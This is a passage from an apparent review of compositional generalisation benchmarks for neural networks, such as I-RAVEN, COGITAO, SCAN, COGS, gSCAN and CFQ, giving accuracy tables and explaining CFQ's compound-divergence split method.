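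The weaker networks' scores may be unreliable, because all 13 networks were trained with one recipe, without tuning for each design, and several did much worse on I-RAVEN than in their original papers. PrAE got 19.5% on I-RAVEN, compared with 77.0% in its original paper, yet it got 68.2% on A/Position. I-RAVEN holds nothing out, so a failure to generalise can't explain the lower score there, and PrAE must have failed to train properly on it.

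### Why A/Position flatters the networks

A/Position looks like the easiest primary regime for the original 13, but many of its test puzzles contain nothing new. Position and number can vary in only three of I-RAVEN's seven layouts: the 2×2 grid, the 3×3 grid and the layout with a small grid inside a larger shape. In the other four (one central shape, left and right, up and down, and one shape inside another), each part of the image holds a single object in a fixed place, so a new rule on position or number changes nothing.

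SCL scored between 93% and 99% on the four fixed layouts. On the other three it scored 51.6%, 43.4% and 60.0%, an average of 52%, which is close to its result on A/Type. DRNet averaged 49.5% on those three layouts, against 77.5% for the regime as a whole. Part of this drop occurs because the grids are harder even without held-out rules, but DRNet still averaged 82% on the same three layouts in I-RAVEN. The 77.5% average mostly hides this loss of about 32 points.

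If PoNG solved every puzzle in the fixed layouts, its overall accuracy of 79.3% would mean it solved about 52% of the rest. The 2025 improvement on A/Position could therefore be anywhere from negligible to substantial on those remaining puzzles.

### I-RAVEN-Mesh

The companion dataset, I-RAVEN-Mesh, adds 1 to 12 lines to each I-RAVEN puzzle, along the edges of a 2×2 grid. One of the four rules governs either the number of lines or their position, and at least one wrong candidate differs from the right answer only in its lines, so a solver can't ignore them. Training and test puzzles come from the same distribution, and the dataset tests whether a network already trained on I-RAVEN learns the line rules from fewer examples.

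When networks were trained on only 1/64 of the training set (about 650 puzzles), earlier training on I-RAVEN raised DRNet's accuracy by 50.6 points and SCL's by 34.8. Five other networks, including RelBase, gained less than 15 points. RelBase scores nearly the same as DRNet on I-RAVEN and on most of the held-out regimes, so the ability to reuse earlier learning after a little new training is different from the ability to apply a withheld rule without new training.

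### Carrying a relation from one attribute to another

In A-I-RAVEN, the first two rows show how the held-out attribute behaves. It is harder to recognise a relation in one attribute and apply it to another. Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) tested this with the Visual Analogy Problems in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*. The top row has three images that show a relation, such as a rising number of shapes. The bottom row has two images in which a different attribute varies, such as line colour, and the solver picks the third from four candidates. If the relation is progression and the lines darken from the first image to the second, they must be darker still in the third.

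There are four relations (XOR, OR, AND and progression) and the same seven attributes as in PGM. The regimes withhold:

- Pairings: seven of the 49 combinations of a source attribute and a target attribute, although both attributes occur in training in other pairings.
- A target attribute: training never uses the colour of shapes or the type of lines as the attribute that carries the relation.
- Values: half of the ten values, split as in PGM's interpolation and extrapolation regimes.

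The choice of wrong candidates mattered as much as the regime. In the normal version, wrong candidates show random values of the target attribute, so usually only the right answer completes any relation, and a network can find it without using the top row. When Hill and colleagues removed the top row from the input, a network still reached 97% accuracy after long training. They then made a contrasting version, in which every wrong candidate completes a different relation. Without the top row, accuracy on this version fell to 32%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

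The next table gives accuracy in per cent on test questions with contrasting candidates. The first two score columns are for the same simple network, and the last two are for later networks.

| Held out | Normal training | Contrasting training | PredRNet, 2023 | PoNG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 48 | 87 | 96 | 98 |
| Shape colour | 50 | 78 | 80 | 81 |
| Line type | 45 | 76 | 82 | 78 |
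| Interpolation | 45 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Extrapolation | 43 | 62 | 72 | 68 |

For the pairings, Hill and colleagues report 58% and 83% in their main text but 48% and 87% in their full results. Either way, the choice of wrong answers makes a large difference, even with the same network and held-out pairings. Much of the failure after normal training therefore comes from a shortcut rather than an inability to transfer relations.

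On questions with random wrong candidates, the network trained on contrasting questions got 70% on held-out pairings, against 82% for the one trained normally. Training on a mixture of both kinds closed most of this gap, with 79% on random questions and 88% on contrasting ones.

Contrasting training also made results more reliable. Hill and colleagues trained WReN ten times on the pairings regime and tested it on an equal mix of both kinds of question. It averaged 72% with normal training, with a standard deviation of 21 points, and 95% with contrasting training, with a standard deviation of under 2 points. Under normal training, some runs reached the general solution and others did not.

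Later networks have nearly solved the pairings and interpolation, as they have in PGM, but they have gained only 3 to 6 points on a new target attribute since 2019. As in PGM's attribute regimes, that failure could come from perception as well as from the transfer.

### Withholding combinations of steps

A network can also fail on a combination of steps even when it can carry out each step alone. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with coloured objects on a grid. The suite has 28 transformations, such as moving an object up by one cell, rotating it by 90 degrees or filling its holes. The network receives a grid and an ordered list of transformations, and must produce the whole resulting grid. Order matters because steps such as cropping an object can't be undone.

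Three settings withhold sequences of transformations, while five others keep the sequence fixed and change the grid. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four network designs from scratch, each with about a million weights, on 100,000 examples per experiment. They used five choices of transformations per setting and three seeds. The scores below are for a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, a design meant for multi-step tasks. A grid counts as correct only if every cell is right.

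| Training | New at test | In-distribution | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps and pairs | Other pairs | 81.0 | 0.1 |
| Pairs only | Other pairs | 79.0 | 0.1 |
| Single steps and pairs | Sequences of three | 82.0 | 7.2 |
| 1–2 objects | 3–4 objects | 93.8 | 85.5 |
| Smaller grids | Larger grids | 92.6 | 54.9 |
| Smaller objects | Larger objects | 92.0 | 27.2 |
| Symmetric, one colour | Asymmetric, several colours | 86.8 | 37.5 |
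| All the easy conditions | All the hard conditions | 80.7 | 8.9 |

The other three designs scored 0.0% on new pairs, and the best result on sequences of three was 8.3%.

The first row shows the clearest failure to recombine. The network was trained on each step alone and in other pairs, and separate experiments confirmed that every design can learn the individual transformations. Strict scoring doesn't explain the result either, since the same scoring gives 81.0% on familiar sequences. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found two kinds of error. Sometimes the network carried out a transformation from training instead of the one listed. In other cases it had learned a pair as a single operation and could not separate the steps to use them elsewhere. Longer training and more examples of the same sequences did not help, but it remains open whether a wider variety of sequences would.

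The changes to the grid are harder to interpret. For example, mirroring a symmetric object can produce the same result as rotating it twice. Training on symmetric objects may then not determine which operation the network should learn, and a mistake on an asymmetric object could be a reasonable guess.

The team also gave versions of the task to pretrained language models, with five worked examples in each prompt. When the prompt named the transformations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems whose combination of transformations appeared in the examples and 14 of 50 with a new combination. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4, respectively. The models' training data are unknown, so "new" means only new to the prompt. Stronger models have since replaced both.

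### Withholding most of the objects

Another design keeps the rules the same but withholds nearly all the objects from training. The Abstract Reasoning Tasks suite has four tasks and 100 objects, only five of which occur in training in the hardest standard regime. In same/different, the solver decides whether two objects match. In relational match-to-sample, it sees a pair and picks another pair with the same relation, either "same" or "different". In distribution of three, it finds which of three objects is missing from the second row. In identity rules, the first row follows a pattern such as ABA, and the solver completes the second row so that it follows the same pattern.

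Eren and colleagues tested their network SLOT-DWN on these tasks. Its first part, like the Slot Abstractor's, is trained beforehand to separate a picture into objects and then stays fixed. The network turns each object's features into a string of bits. Small lookup tables then compare the bits at the same position in two objects' strings, using the same tables for every pair. The result describes how the two objects differ rather than what they are, so it can stay useful when the objects are new.

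The figures below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with 95 objects withheld. OCRA, an earlier network, also separates objects first but uses a transformer to compare them.

| Task | ResNet-50 | OCRA | SLOT-DWN | SLOT-DWN, no objects withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 67 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| Match-to-sample | 50 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| Distribution of three | 50 | 86 | 84 | 99 |
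| Identity rules | 55 | 93 | 91 | 99 |

The difference between the two object-based networks is larger when training uses even fewer objects. With two training objects, SLOT-DWN scored 85.3% on same/different and OCRA scored 66.5%. With four, SLOT-DWN scored 72.1% on distribution of three and OCRA scored 65.6%. When training also left out reordered versions of the rows, SLOT-DWN fell to 57.9% and OCRA to 27.4%.

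These are strong results, but all four tasks depend on recognising whether objects are the same, and SLOT-DWN has a comparison of this kind built in. Its success shows that a network with the right built-in structure can apply one relation to new objects, which is narrower than learning to apply any rule to any attribute. The model needs both the built-in comparison and the part that separates objects. Accuracy on distribution of three fell from 84.4% to 60.8% when Eren and colleagues replaced the object-separating part with an ordinary image encoder, and to 67.1% when they kept that part but let the network learn which bits to compare.

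SLOT-DWN has less of an advantage on matrix puzzles with richer rules. Eren and colleagues trained networks on puzzles with simple geometric shapes and tested them on card suits and stars. With one relation per puzzle, SLOT-DWN's accuracy fell from 94.4% on familiar shapes to 83.8% on new ones, and the Slot Abstractor's fell from 99.5% to 92.3%. With three relations, SLOT-DWN's fell from 80.3% to 70.4% and the Slot Abstractor's from 88.3% to 78.3%.

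Some of SLOT-DWN's loss of accuracy begins in perception. Eren and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which attribute a puzzle's rule governed, using the objects' bits before any comparison. For rules on size or shade, the classifiers were at least 97% accurate on both familiar and new shapes. Between familiar and new shapes, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 44.7% for rules on shape and from 64.8% to 40.1% for rules on rotation. The bits for an unfamiliar shape carry less usable information about its form and orientation, so the lookup tables receive less information before they apply any rule.

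## Language tasks that withhold words, structures and lengths

Networks tested on COGITAO could carry out single steps but failed on new sequences of them. Researchers had seen similar failures in language tasks, where they train small networks on invented or simplified languages and control every training example. The main tasks date from 2017 to 2024, so the first scores on each are out of date. Later designs have fully solved one task, SCAN.

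### SCAN: turning commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language of 13 words and six actions. Its grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. One of them is "jump opposite left after walk around left":

1. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: `LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK`.
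2. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping: `LTURN LTURN JUMP`.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is the eight actions from step 1 followed by the three from step 2.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then output the actions one at a time. They split the commands in three ways. The scores are for the best variant on each split, averaged over five runs.

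- Random split: training uses 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 4% of the commands in training, one of the networks still reached about 93%.
- Length split: training uses commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test uses those that need 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.
- Jump split: training includes "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every command for the other verbs. The test uses longer commands such as "jump twice", and the best score was 1.2%.

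Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only what Hadley calls weak systematicity. The jump split is meant to test strong systematicity, though it contains no nested sentences.

In a variant of the jump split, "turn left" was the command that appeared only in isolation during training, and the best network scored 90.3%. The action `LTURN` also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how to use it. The networks lacked such examples for `JUMP`, which occurs in the answer to only one training command. The network's internal representation of "jump" therefore stayed far from those of the other verbs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "run" scored 0.73 with its nearest neighbour, "look", but "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest, "run".

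Accuracy rose gradually as more of the longer "jump" commands were added to training. With eight in training, accuracy on the remaining longer "jump" commands was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. A learner that had learned that "jump" is a verb like "walk" should not need 32 examples.

Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small English–French translation task. They added an invented adjective to the training data by repeating "I am daxy" 1,000 times. The network then translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are daxy" correctly, although it got all eight right with "tired", which appeared in 80 training constructions.

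### New arrangements of familiar words

The jump split mixes two difficulties, because the network must learn a word from a single context and also combine it with others. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, removed the first one by testing only words that occur often in training. They used the best all-round network from the earlier study and withheld four kinds of phrase:

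| Withheld phrase | Examples that remain in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4 |
| any verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6 |
| any verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5 |
| any verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5 |

The network could apply "around right" to a new verb, but it could not work out what "around right" means from "around left" and "right". The third row also shows that length is not the whole explanation, since "jump right" is shorter than many of the training commands.

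Adding commands with just one verb, as in "look around right", to the training data fixed the failure in the last row, and the network then did almost perfectly on "jump around right". But it needed many such commands, since accuracy was only about 70% with 64 of them and peaked with 512. Loula and colleagues concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases instead of learning the general rule.

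### What repaired SCAN

By 2020 several groups had repaired the jump split. Liu, An and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, compared these repairs with their own network, LANE. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Design | What it adds | Jump | Around right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | nothing | 1.2 | 2.5 | 13.8 |
| Convolutional network | reads words in small groups | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
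| Syntactic attention | separates word order from word meaning | 91.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CGPS | separates verbs from the words that modify them | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| GECA | makes extra training examples by swapping fragments | 87.0 | 82.0 | – |
| Equivariant network | has the interchangeability of verbs built in | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |
| Program synthesis | writes explicit rules in a format set by hand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
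| LANE | replaces phrases with variables | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of these designs give the network some form of the information that verbs are interchangeable, which it needs for the jump split but which doesn't help with longer commands. A network trained by meta-learning, on many versions of the task, similarly scored 99.9% on the jump split but 16.6% on length. Some methods also gave inconsistent results between runs. The method from *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), in the third row of the table, averaged 91.0% on the jump split with a standard deviation of 27.4 points.

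LANE works through a command in small steps. Suppose it has reached the form "x after y twice", where x and y are variables and its memory holds `WALK` for y. One part of the network picks out "y twice" as a phrase it can translate. A second part translates this as "y y", fills in `WALK WALK`, and stores the result as the new value of y, which leaves the command "x after y". Each step deals with a short, familiar phrase however long the whole command is, which is probably why LANE passes the length split. Its accuracy also held up on an extended version of SCAN, where training commands contained at most two "and"s and test commands up to nine. It scored 100% on SCAN splits that maximise a measured distance between training and test data.

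This success depends on variables built into LANE's design, a training reward for general rules that it can reuse, and a schedule that goes from short commands to long ones. Without the reward, LANE still scored 100% on the jump and length splits but 0% on "around right". It learned nothing when trained without the schedule.

Networks have already scored 100% on these splits, so the splits can no longer show whether a later design is better. *Jump to better conclusions* argued early on that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. SCAN's tiny grammar also leaves out most of what makes language hard.

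### Five tests in PCFG SET

"Compositional" can mean several things, and a network might meet one definition but not another. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses five tests, built around an artificial task called PCFG SET. The input is a list of functions with strings of symbols to edit, and the output is the edited string. For example, `repeat A B C` gives `A B C A B C`. In `echo remove_first D K , E F`, the inner function drops the first string, leaving `E F`, and `echo` then doubles the last symbol to give `E F F`.

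Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 examples, with lengths and depths of nesting that match those of English sentences. They trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer, three times each. The transformer is the design behind today's large language models, and it relates all the words of an input to each other directly. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | What the score measures | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
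|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | correct answers | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | correct answers | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | correct answers | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, common synonym | unchanged answers | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Substitutivity, rare synonym | unchanged answers | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | unchanged answers | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | exceptions treated by the rule, at the peak | 68 | 79 | 88 |

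The systematicity test withholds four pairs of neighbouring functions from training. One is `swap repeat`, where `swap` exchanges the first and last symbols, so that `swap repeat A B C` gives `C B C A B A`. Both functions are common in training, but `swap` never comes directly before `repeat`. Vegner and colleagues think the test probably requires only weak systematicity, because most functions will have occurred in most positions during training. Even so, the transformer got 53% of the test examples right, 20 points less than on the random split. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks learn some pairs of functions as single units, much as the networks in COGITAO did.

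The productivity test trains networks on examples with up to eight functions and tests them on examples with at least nine. Longer examples offer more chances for error, so Hupkes and colleagues compared the results with those of networks whose training had included long examples. Leaving long examples out of training lowered the transformer's score at every number of functions. The other two networks did about as poorly on long examples whether or not their training had included them.

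Hupkes and colleagues tested substitutivity, or whether a network treats synonyms alike, by giving `repeat` a second name, `repeat_syn`, and checking whether the network's answer stayed the same when they swapped the two. When both names were equally common in training, the transformer was consistent in 98% of cases. Its consistency fell to 90% when the new name occurred only in a few examples with a single function. Two answers can also agree because both are right. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the transformer's answers agreed only 34% of the time, so it had not fully treated the two names as the same word.

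The localism test compares a network's answer to a whole expression with the answer it reaches in steps. In `echo append C , prepend B , A`, the innermost part, `prepend B , A`, gives `A B`. Then `append C , A B` gives `C A B`, and `echo` gives `C A B B`. A network that works from the inside out should give the same answer both ways, but the tested networks did so only about half the time.

The most common cause of errors was an intermediate string of more than five symbols, the longest that functions act on directly in training. A network might solve `reverse echo A B C D E` but fail on `reverse A B C D E E`, which has the same answer. The recurrent network's accuracy dropped to zero when a string exceeded five symbols. It had apparently learned to reverse strings of familiar lengths but not a general rule for reversing.

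The last test measures whether networks overgeneralise rules as they learn. Young children sometimes say "goed", applying the past-tense rule to an irregular verb, which is evidence that they have the rule. Hupkes and colleagues planted similar exceptions in the training data. By the rules, `reverse echo A B C` gives `C C B A`, but the training data gave `A B C C`. When exceptions made up 0.1% of the uses of the less common function, the transformer applied the general rule to 88% of these exceptions at the peak of overgeneralisation. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised.

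The overgeneralisation result offsets the others by showing that networks do pick up general rules. Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the three networks for the task, so they warn against judging the designs by these scores.

### COGS: known words in new roles, and new structures

COGS, Kim and Linzen's semantic parsing task, is closer to English. Its 24,155 training examples omit 21 kinds of combination, each tested with 1,000 sentences. In most cases, a single training example introduces the word being tested.

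| What is new at test | Cases | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in another role | 4 | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. |
| Word seen only in isolation | 5 | shark | A shark examined the child. |
| Verb in another construction | 6 | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Noun with another class of verb | 3 | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
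| Modifier on the subject | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Deeper nesting | 2 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

The 18 cases in the first four rows require lexical generalisation. The test sentence has a familiar structure, but a particular word never appeared in that structure during training. The three cases in the last two rows require structural generalisation, because the structure is new. In training, phrases like "on the table" modify objects but never subjects, and nesting is at most two levels deep, compared with three to twelve levels at test.

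The networks had near-perfect scores on ordinary sentences. On the held-out sentences, the transformer scored 35%, a recurrent network that reads left to right scored 32%, and one that reads in both directions scored 16%. These lower scores varied widely between seeds, as described earlier.

These averages combine accuracy at or near zero on all three structural cases with higher accuracy on the lexical ones. Since the structural cases supply a seventh of the test sentences, the transformer must have got about 41% of the lexical sentences right. Some lexical cases were easy; for example, every run of the transformer scored nearly 100% on turning active verbs into passives. Raising the number of introductory examples per word from one to 100 improved lexical generalisation in all three networks. Making the transformer five times larger did not raise its score.

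A network could therefore score 86% on COGS without parsing a single new structure. Bingzhi Li and colleagues built SLOG in 2023 to correct this imbalance. It adds 17 structural cases, again with 1,000 test sentences each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) lists them in four groups:

- six cases of deeper nesting, including clauses inside the middle of other clauses, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased saw"
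- four cases that move a modifier, such as a relative clause, from the object to the subject
- one case that changes which part of a relative clause is missing
- six cases with questions that begin with words like "what" or "who"

The paper calls SLOG the current standard test of structural generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues consider it a compelling test of strong systematicity. Researchers are still working on it in 2026, for example in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026). Even pretrained models have difficulty learning clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), additional training on changing sentence structure raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points at five or more levels of embedding.

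#### Is it the nesting or the length of the answer?

On COGS sentences with three to five levels of nesting, the best of Kim and Linzen's networks got 3% right. People can understand this kind of nesting at those depths, so unreasonable test sentences don't fully explain the low scores. Deeper sentences also need longer answers, and either the depth or the length could be causing the errors.

In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the network ended its answer too early. Even in familiar structures, the transformer scored only 13% on ordinary test sentences with answers of more than 95 symbols, so length alone could account for most of its failure. The left-to-right recurrent network scored 68% on those sentences but about 2% on deeper chains of phrases like "on the table", so length cannot be the main reason it failed. Vegner and colleagues add that the same networks did much better on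 new structures in ReCOGS, a version of COGS that rewrites the answers without changing their meaning and separates length from depth.

On SCAN, Lake and Baroni tested the effect of early stopping by making the networks write exactly the right number of actions. The best network's score on the length split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still fell as the required output got longer, from 95.8% on commands that needed 24 actions to 22.8% on those that needed 48. On PCFG SET, only 6–22% of the wrong answers to long examples were fragments of the right answer, so early stopping was a minor cause of those errors.

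### gSCAN: commands that depend on a scene

In SCAN, a command always has the same correct action sequence. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) suspected that the methods that had succeeded on SCAN relied on this. Replacing "walk" with "jump" changes only the corresponding actions, and that substitution can be built into a network. In their benchmark, gSCAN, commands refer to objects on a grid, so replacing "small" with "big" may change which object the command refers to and therefore the whole route.

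Ruis and colleagues trained a network that combines a recurrent part for the command with a convolutional part for the grid. They also trained it with GECA's extra examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Split | What training leaves out | Network | With GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| B | calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0 | 34.9 |
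| C | red squares as the target | 23.5 | 78.8 |
| D | targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E | calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| F | pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| G | "cautiously", except for one example | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| H | "pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 11.8 |
| I | routes of more than 15 actions | 2.1 | – |

Split F is the only clear success. Large objects are heavy and need two pushes to move one cell. The training data include many examples of size-3 squares being pulled and of other large objects being pushed, but none of size-3 squares being pushed. The network still correctly treated these squares as heavy.

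Some of the middling scores overstate what the network learned. In split E, the network scored highest, at 53%, when the command also named a colour. The grid then contains two circles of that colour in different sizes, so choosing between them at random would be correct half the time. Split B's score varied by 39 points between runs, so its average means little.

In split D the network followed part of the command. It attended to the correct cell and ended up in the right row or column in 63% of cases, but it walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. It had never produced the required pattern of turns in training. In split I, accuracy fell sharply as the action sequences got longer, from 95% on new examples with up to 15 actions to 19% at 16 and below 2% at 17.

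GECA fixed many of the failures on split C, because it can turn "red circle" into "red square". Better network designs improved results on other gSCAN splits. In a 2021 paper on the benchmark, subtitled "What is Nearly Solved and What is Next?", Qiu and colleagues used a network with a form of attention that links the words directly to the scene.

### Distractors, new combinations and deeper instructions

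In *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of link more systematically. Their benchmark, gCOG, asks questions about coloured letters on a 10×10 grid. Asking whether an orange "t" exists has depth 1. An instruction of depth 3 contains a condition: if a pink "t" exists, give the location of the blue "z", and otherwise give the shape of the green object. Nesting further conditions inside it makes the instruction deeper.

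Ito and colleagues trained six network designs from scratch. Two of them process the question and the grid separately and then join them by cross-attention, which uses one input to select the relevant parts of the other.

The distractor test adds irrelevant objects to the grids, one to five in training and up to 40 in testing. All the designs handled new grids like those in training, but only the two with cross-attention did very well on the crowded grids.

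The systematic test uses combinations that were absent from training. For example, a network might be trained on questions about whether a blue "a" exists and where the red "b" is, then tested on whether a red "b" exists. Every design scored above 78%, and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%, compared with 33% for chance. New combinations at depth 3 were harder. The best network scored 65.7% on them, but it scored only 75.4% on new examples of familiar combinations, so most of its errors had little to do with novelty. Plain transformers with more layers did better on both the distractor and the systematic tests.

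Networks can now manage new combinations of familiar parts in several of these tasks, with the help of extra examples, built-in variables or better links between inputs. Standard networks still commonly fail on examples longer or deeper than those in training, from SCAN to gSCAN and gCOG. In gCOG's productive test, networks train on instructions of depth 1 and 3 and are tested on depth 5 and 7. All six designs scored at or below chance. Adding layers did not help, and neither did a different way of encoding word positions that had helped transformers with longer inputs in other tasks.

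This failure is more informative than the earlier ones because every answer in gCOG is a single label, so a network can't fail by ending a long answer too early or going wrong partway through it. The network also receives the grid as symbols rather than pixels, so it doesn't have to recognise objects in an image. The remaining difficulty is the instruction, which is longer and more deeply nested than any in training. However, the largest network tested had only four layers, so the experiments don't show whether a much larger one would fail in the same way.

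## Splits set by a measured distance between training and test

In the designs described so far, researchers chose by hand what to withhold, such as the word "jump" or rules on the colour of shapes. This gives them no common scale for comparing splits. Recurrent networks failed SCAN's jump split but easily handled the one that withheld only "jump around right", and researchers had no way to measure that difference in difficulty before training a network. They can instead define a distance between training and test data, choose a value for it, and have a program search for a split with that value.

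### Atoms and compounds in CFQ

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues introduced this approach in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), along with a dataset called Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, such as whether a certain person's spouse produced "Soldier Blue". A network has to translate each question into a query in the SPARQL language that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a large database of facts.

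A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. The atoms are individual rules, and the compounds are combinations of rules within a question. In a simplified example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets use the same verbs, names and question forms, but "who" goes with "produced" only in the test.

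Keysers and colleagues want each atom to be about as frequent in the test set as in the training set, and the compounds to differ as much as possible. If the atom frequencies differed too, a low score might only mean that the test contained many words that were rare in training.

### The distance formula

Let p be the share of an atom or compound in the training data and q its share in the test data. The divergence is

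`D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)`

where the sum runs over all the atoms, or all the compounds. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and test have nothing in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike, and 0.1 for compounds.

To see what the exponent does, suppose there are only two compounds, A and B, which make up 10% and 90% of the test.

| Training shares of A and B | D with α = 0.5 | D with α = 0.1 |
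|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With α = 0.1, the divergence in the second row is 1 − (0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) = 1 − (0.125 + 0.722), or about 0.15. In the last row, the term for B is zero, so the divergence is 1 − 0.126, or about 0.87. Raising a small share to the power 0.1 brings it most of the way to 1, but zero stays zero. The divergence therefore stays low as long as B occurs at all in training and rises sharply when B is absent, to nearly 0.9, the share of the test made up of compounds missing from training.

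Keysers and colleagues judged that whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. Frequency can still matter a great deal, as it did for the longer "jump" commands in SCAN.

Compounds also overlap, since a large one contains smaller ones. To avoid double counting, the method gives little weight to a compound that nearly always appears inside the same larger one.

### Building a split to a target

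The splitting program starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to each in turn. At each step it picks the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. It chooses the first question at random, so repeated runs produce different splits with about the same divergence.

For the hardest splits, the target is the highest compound divergence that the program can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Keysers and colleagues made three of these for CFQ, each with about 96,000 training questions, and three for SCAN. They also measured some older kinds of split on the same scale:

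| Split | Compound divergence, CFQ | Compound divergence, SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| No shared answer patterns | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Longer answers at test | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Maximum divergence | 0.69–0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |

The second row is a version of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' split by query, on which their template system failed. By this measure, it hardly differs from a random split of CFQ. A test set can consist entirely of new query patterns and still share almost all its smaller combinations with the training data.

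### Accuracy falls as divergence rises

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on splits with divergences from zero to the maximum, in steps of 0.1. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent at the two ends of the range:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
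| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits (measured by R²), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11–22%.

Length still plays some part. In the maximum-divergence splits of CFQ, the training answers are on average 16–27% shorter than the test answers, and the split by answer length was harder than its divergence would predict. The networks' wrong answers were also about 20% too short. The most common mistake was to leave out a clause. For example, when a question asked who "executive produced and edited" some films, the best network's answer left out the clause for "executive produced".

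Accuracy can also differ considerably between splits with the same divergence. The three hardest CFQ splits have almost equal divergences, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on one of them. Their averages over all three splits are below 20%, so they must have averaged under 14% on the other two. Divergences are even less comparable across datasets. Networks stayed close to 100% accuracy on SCAN up to a divergence of about 0.2, but not on CFQ, perhaps because SCAN has only 38 rules.

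LANE solved SCAN's maximum-divergence splits, so a high divergence doesn't make a split impossible. But a method that works on one kind of withheld combination may not work on another. Although CGPS nearly solved the jump split, its accuracy declines with divergence in the same way as that of ordinary networks, according to follow-up work described by Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) in *-CFQ*.

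### Does more data close the gap?

Tsarkov and colleagues tested whether networks would learn to recombine rules if they had more examples. They generated almost ten million questions, about 41 times as many as in CFQ, and trained transformers on sets of about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 questions.

Even with the largest training sets, a compound divergence of just 0.2 gave error rates about ten times those on a random split. As the training set grew, errors on random splits began to level off at 100,000 to 300,000 examples. At higher divergences, errors fell very slowly at first, then faster, and were still falling at the largest sizes.

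The team kept the network size and the number of training steps fixed, and suspects that this caused the levelling-off. The experiment therefore shows how much extra data can help one moderately sized transformer, but not how much increasing data and network size together could help.

Another experiment used a wider range of language and only random splits. Adding 15 rules for sentence structure raised the error rate considerably more than adding 187 rules for vocabulary, even though the new vocabulary allows many more questions. COGS showed the same contrast between words and structures.

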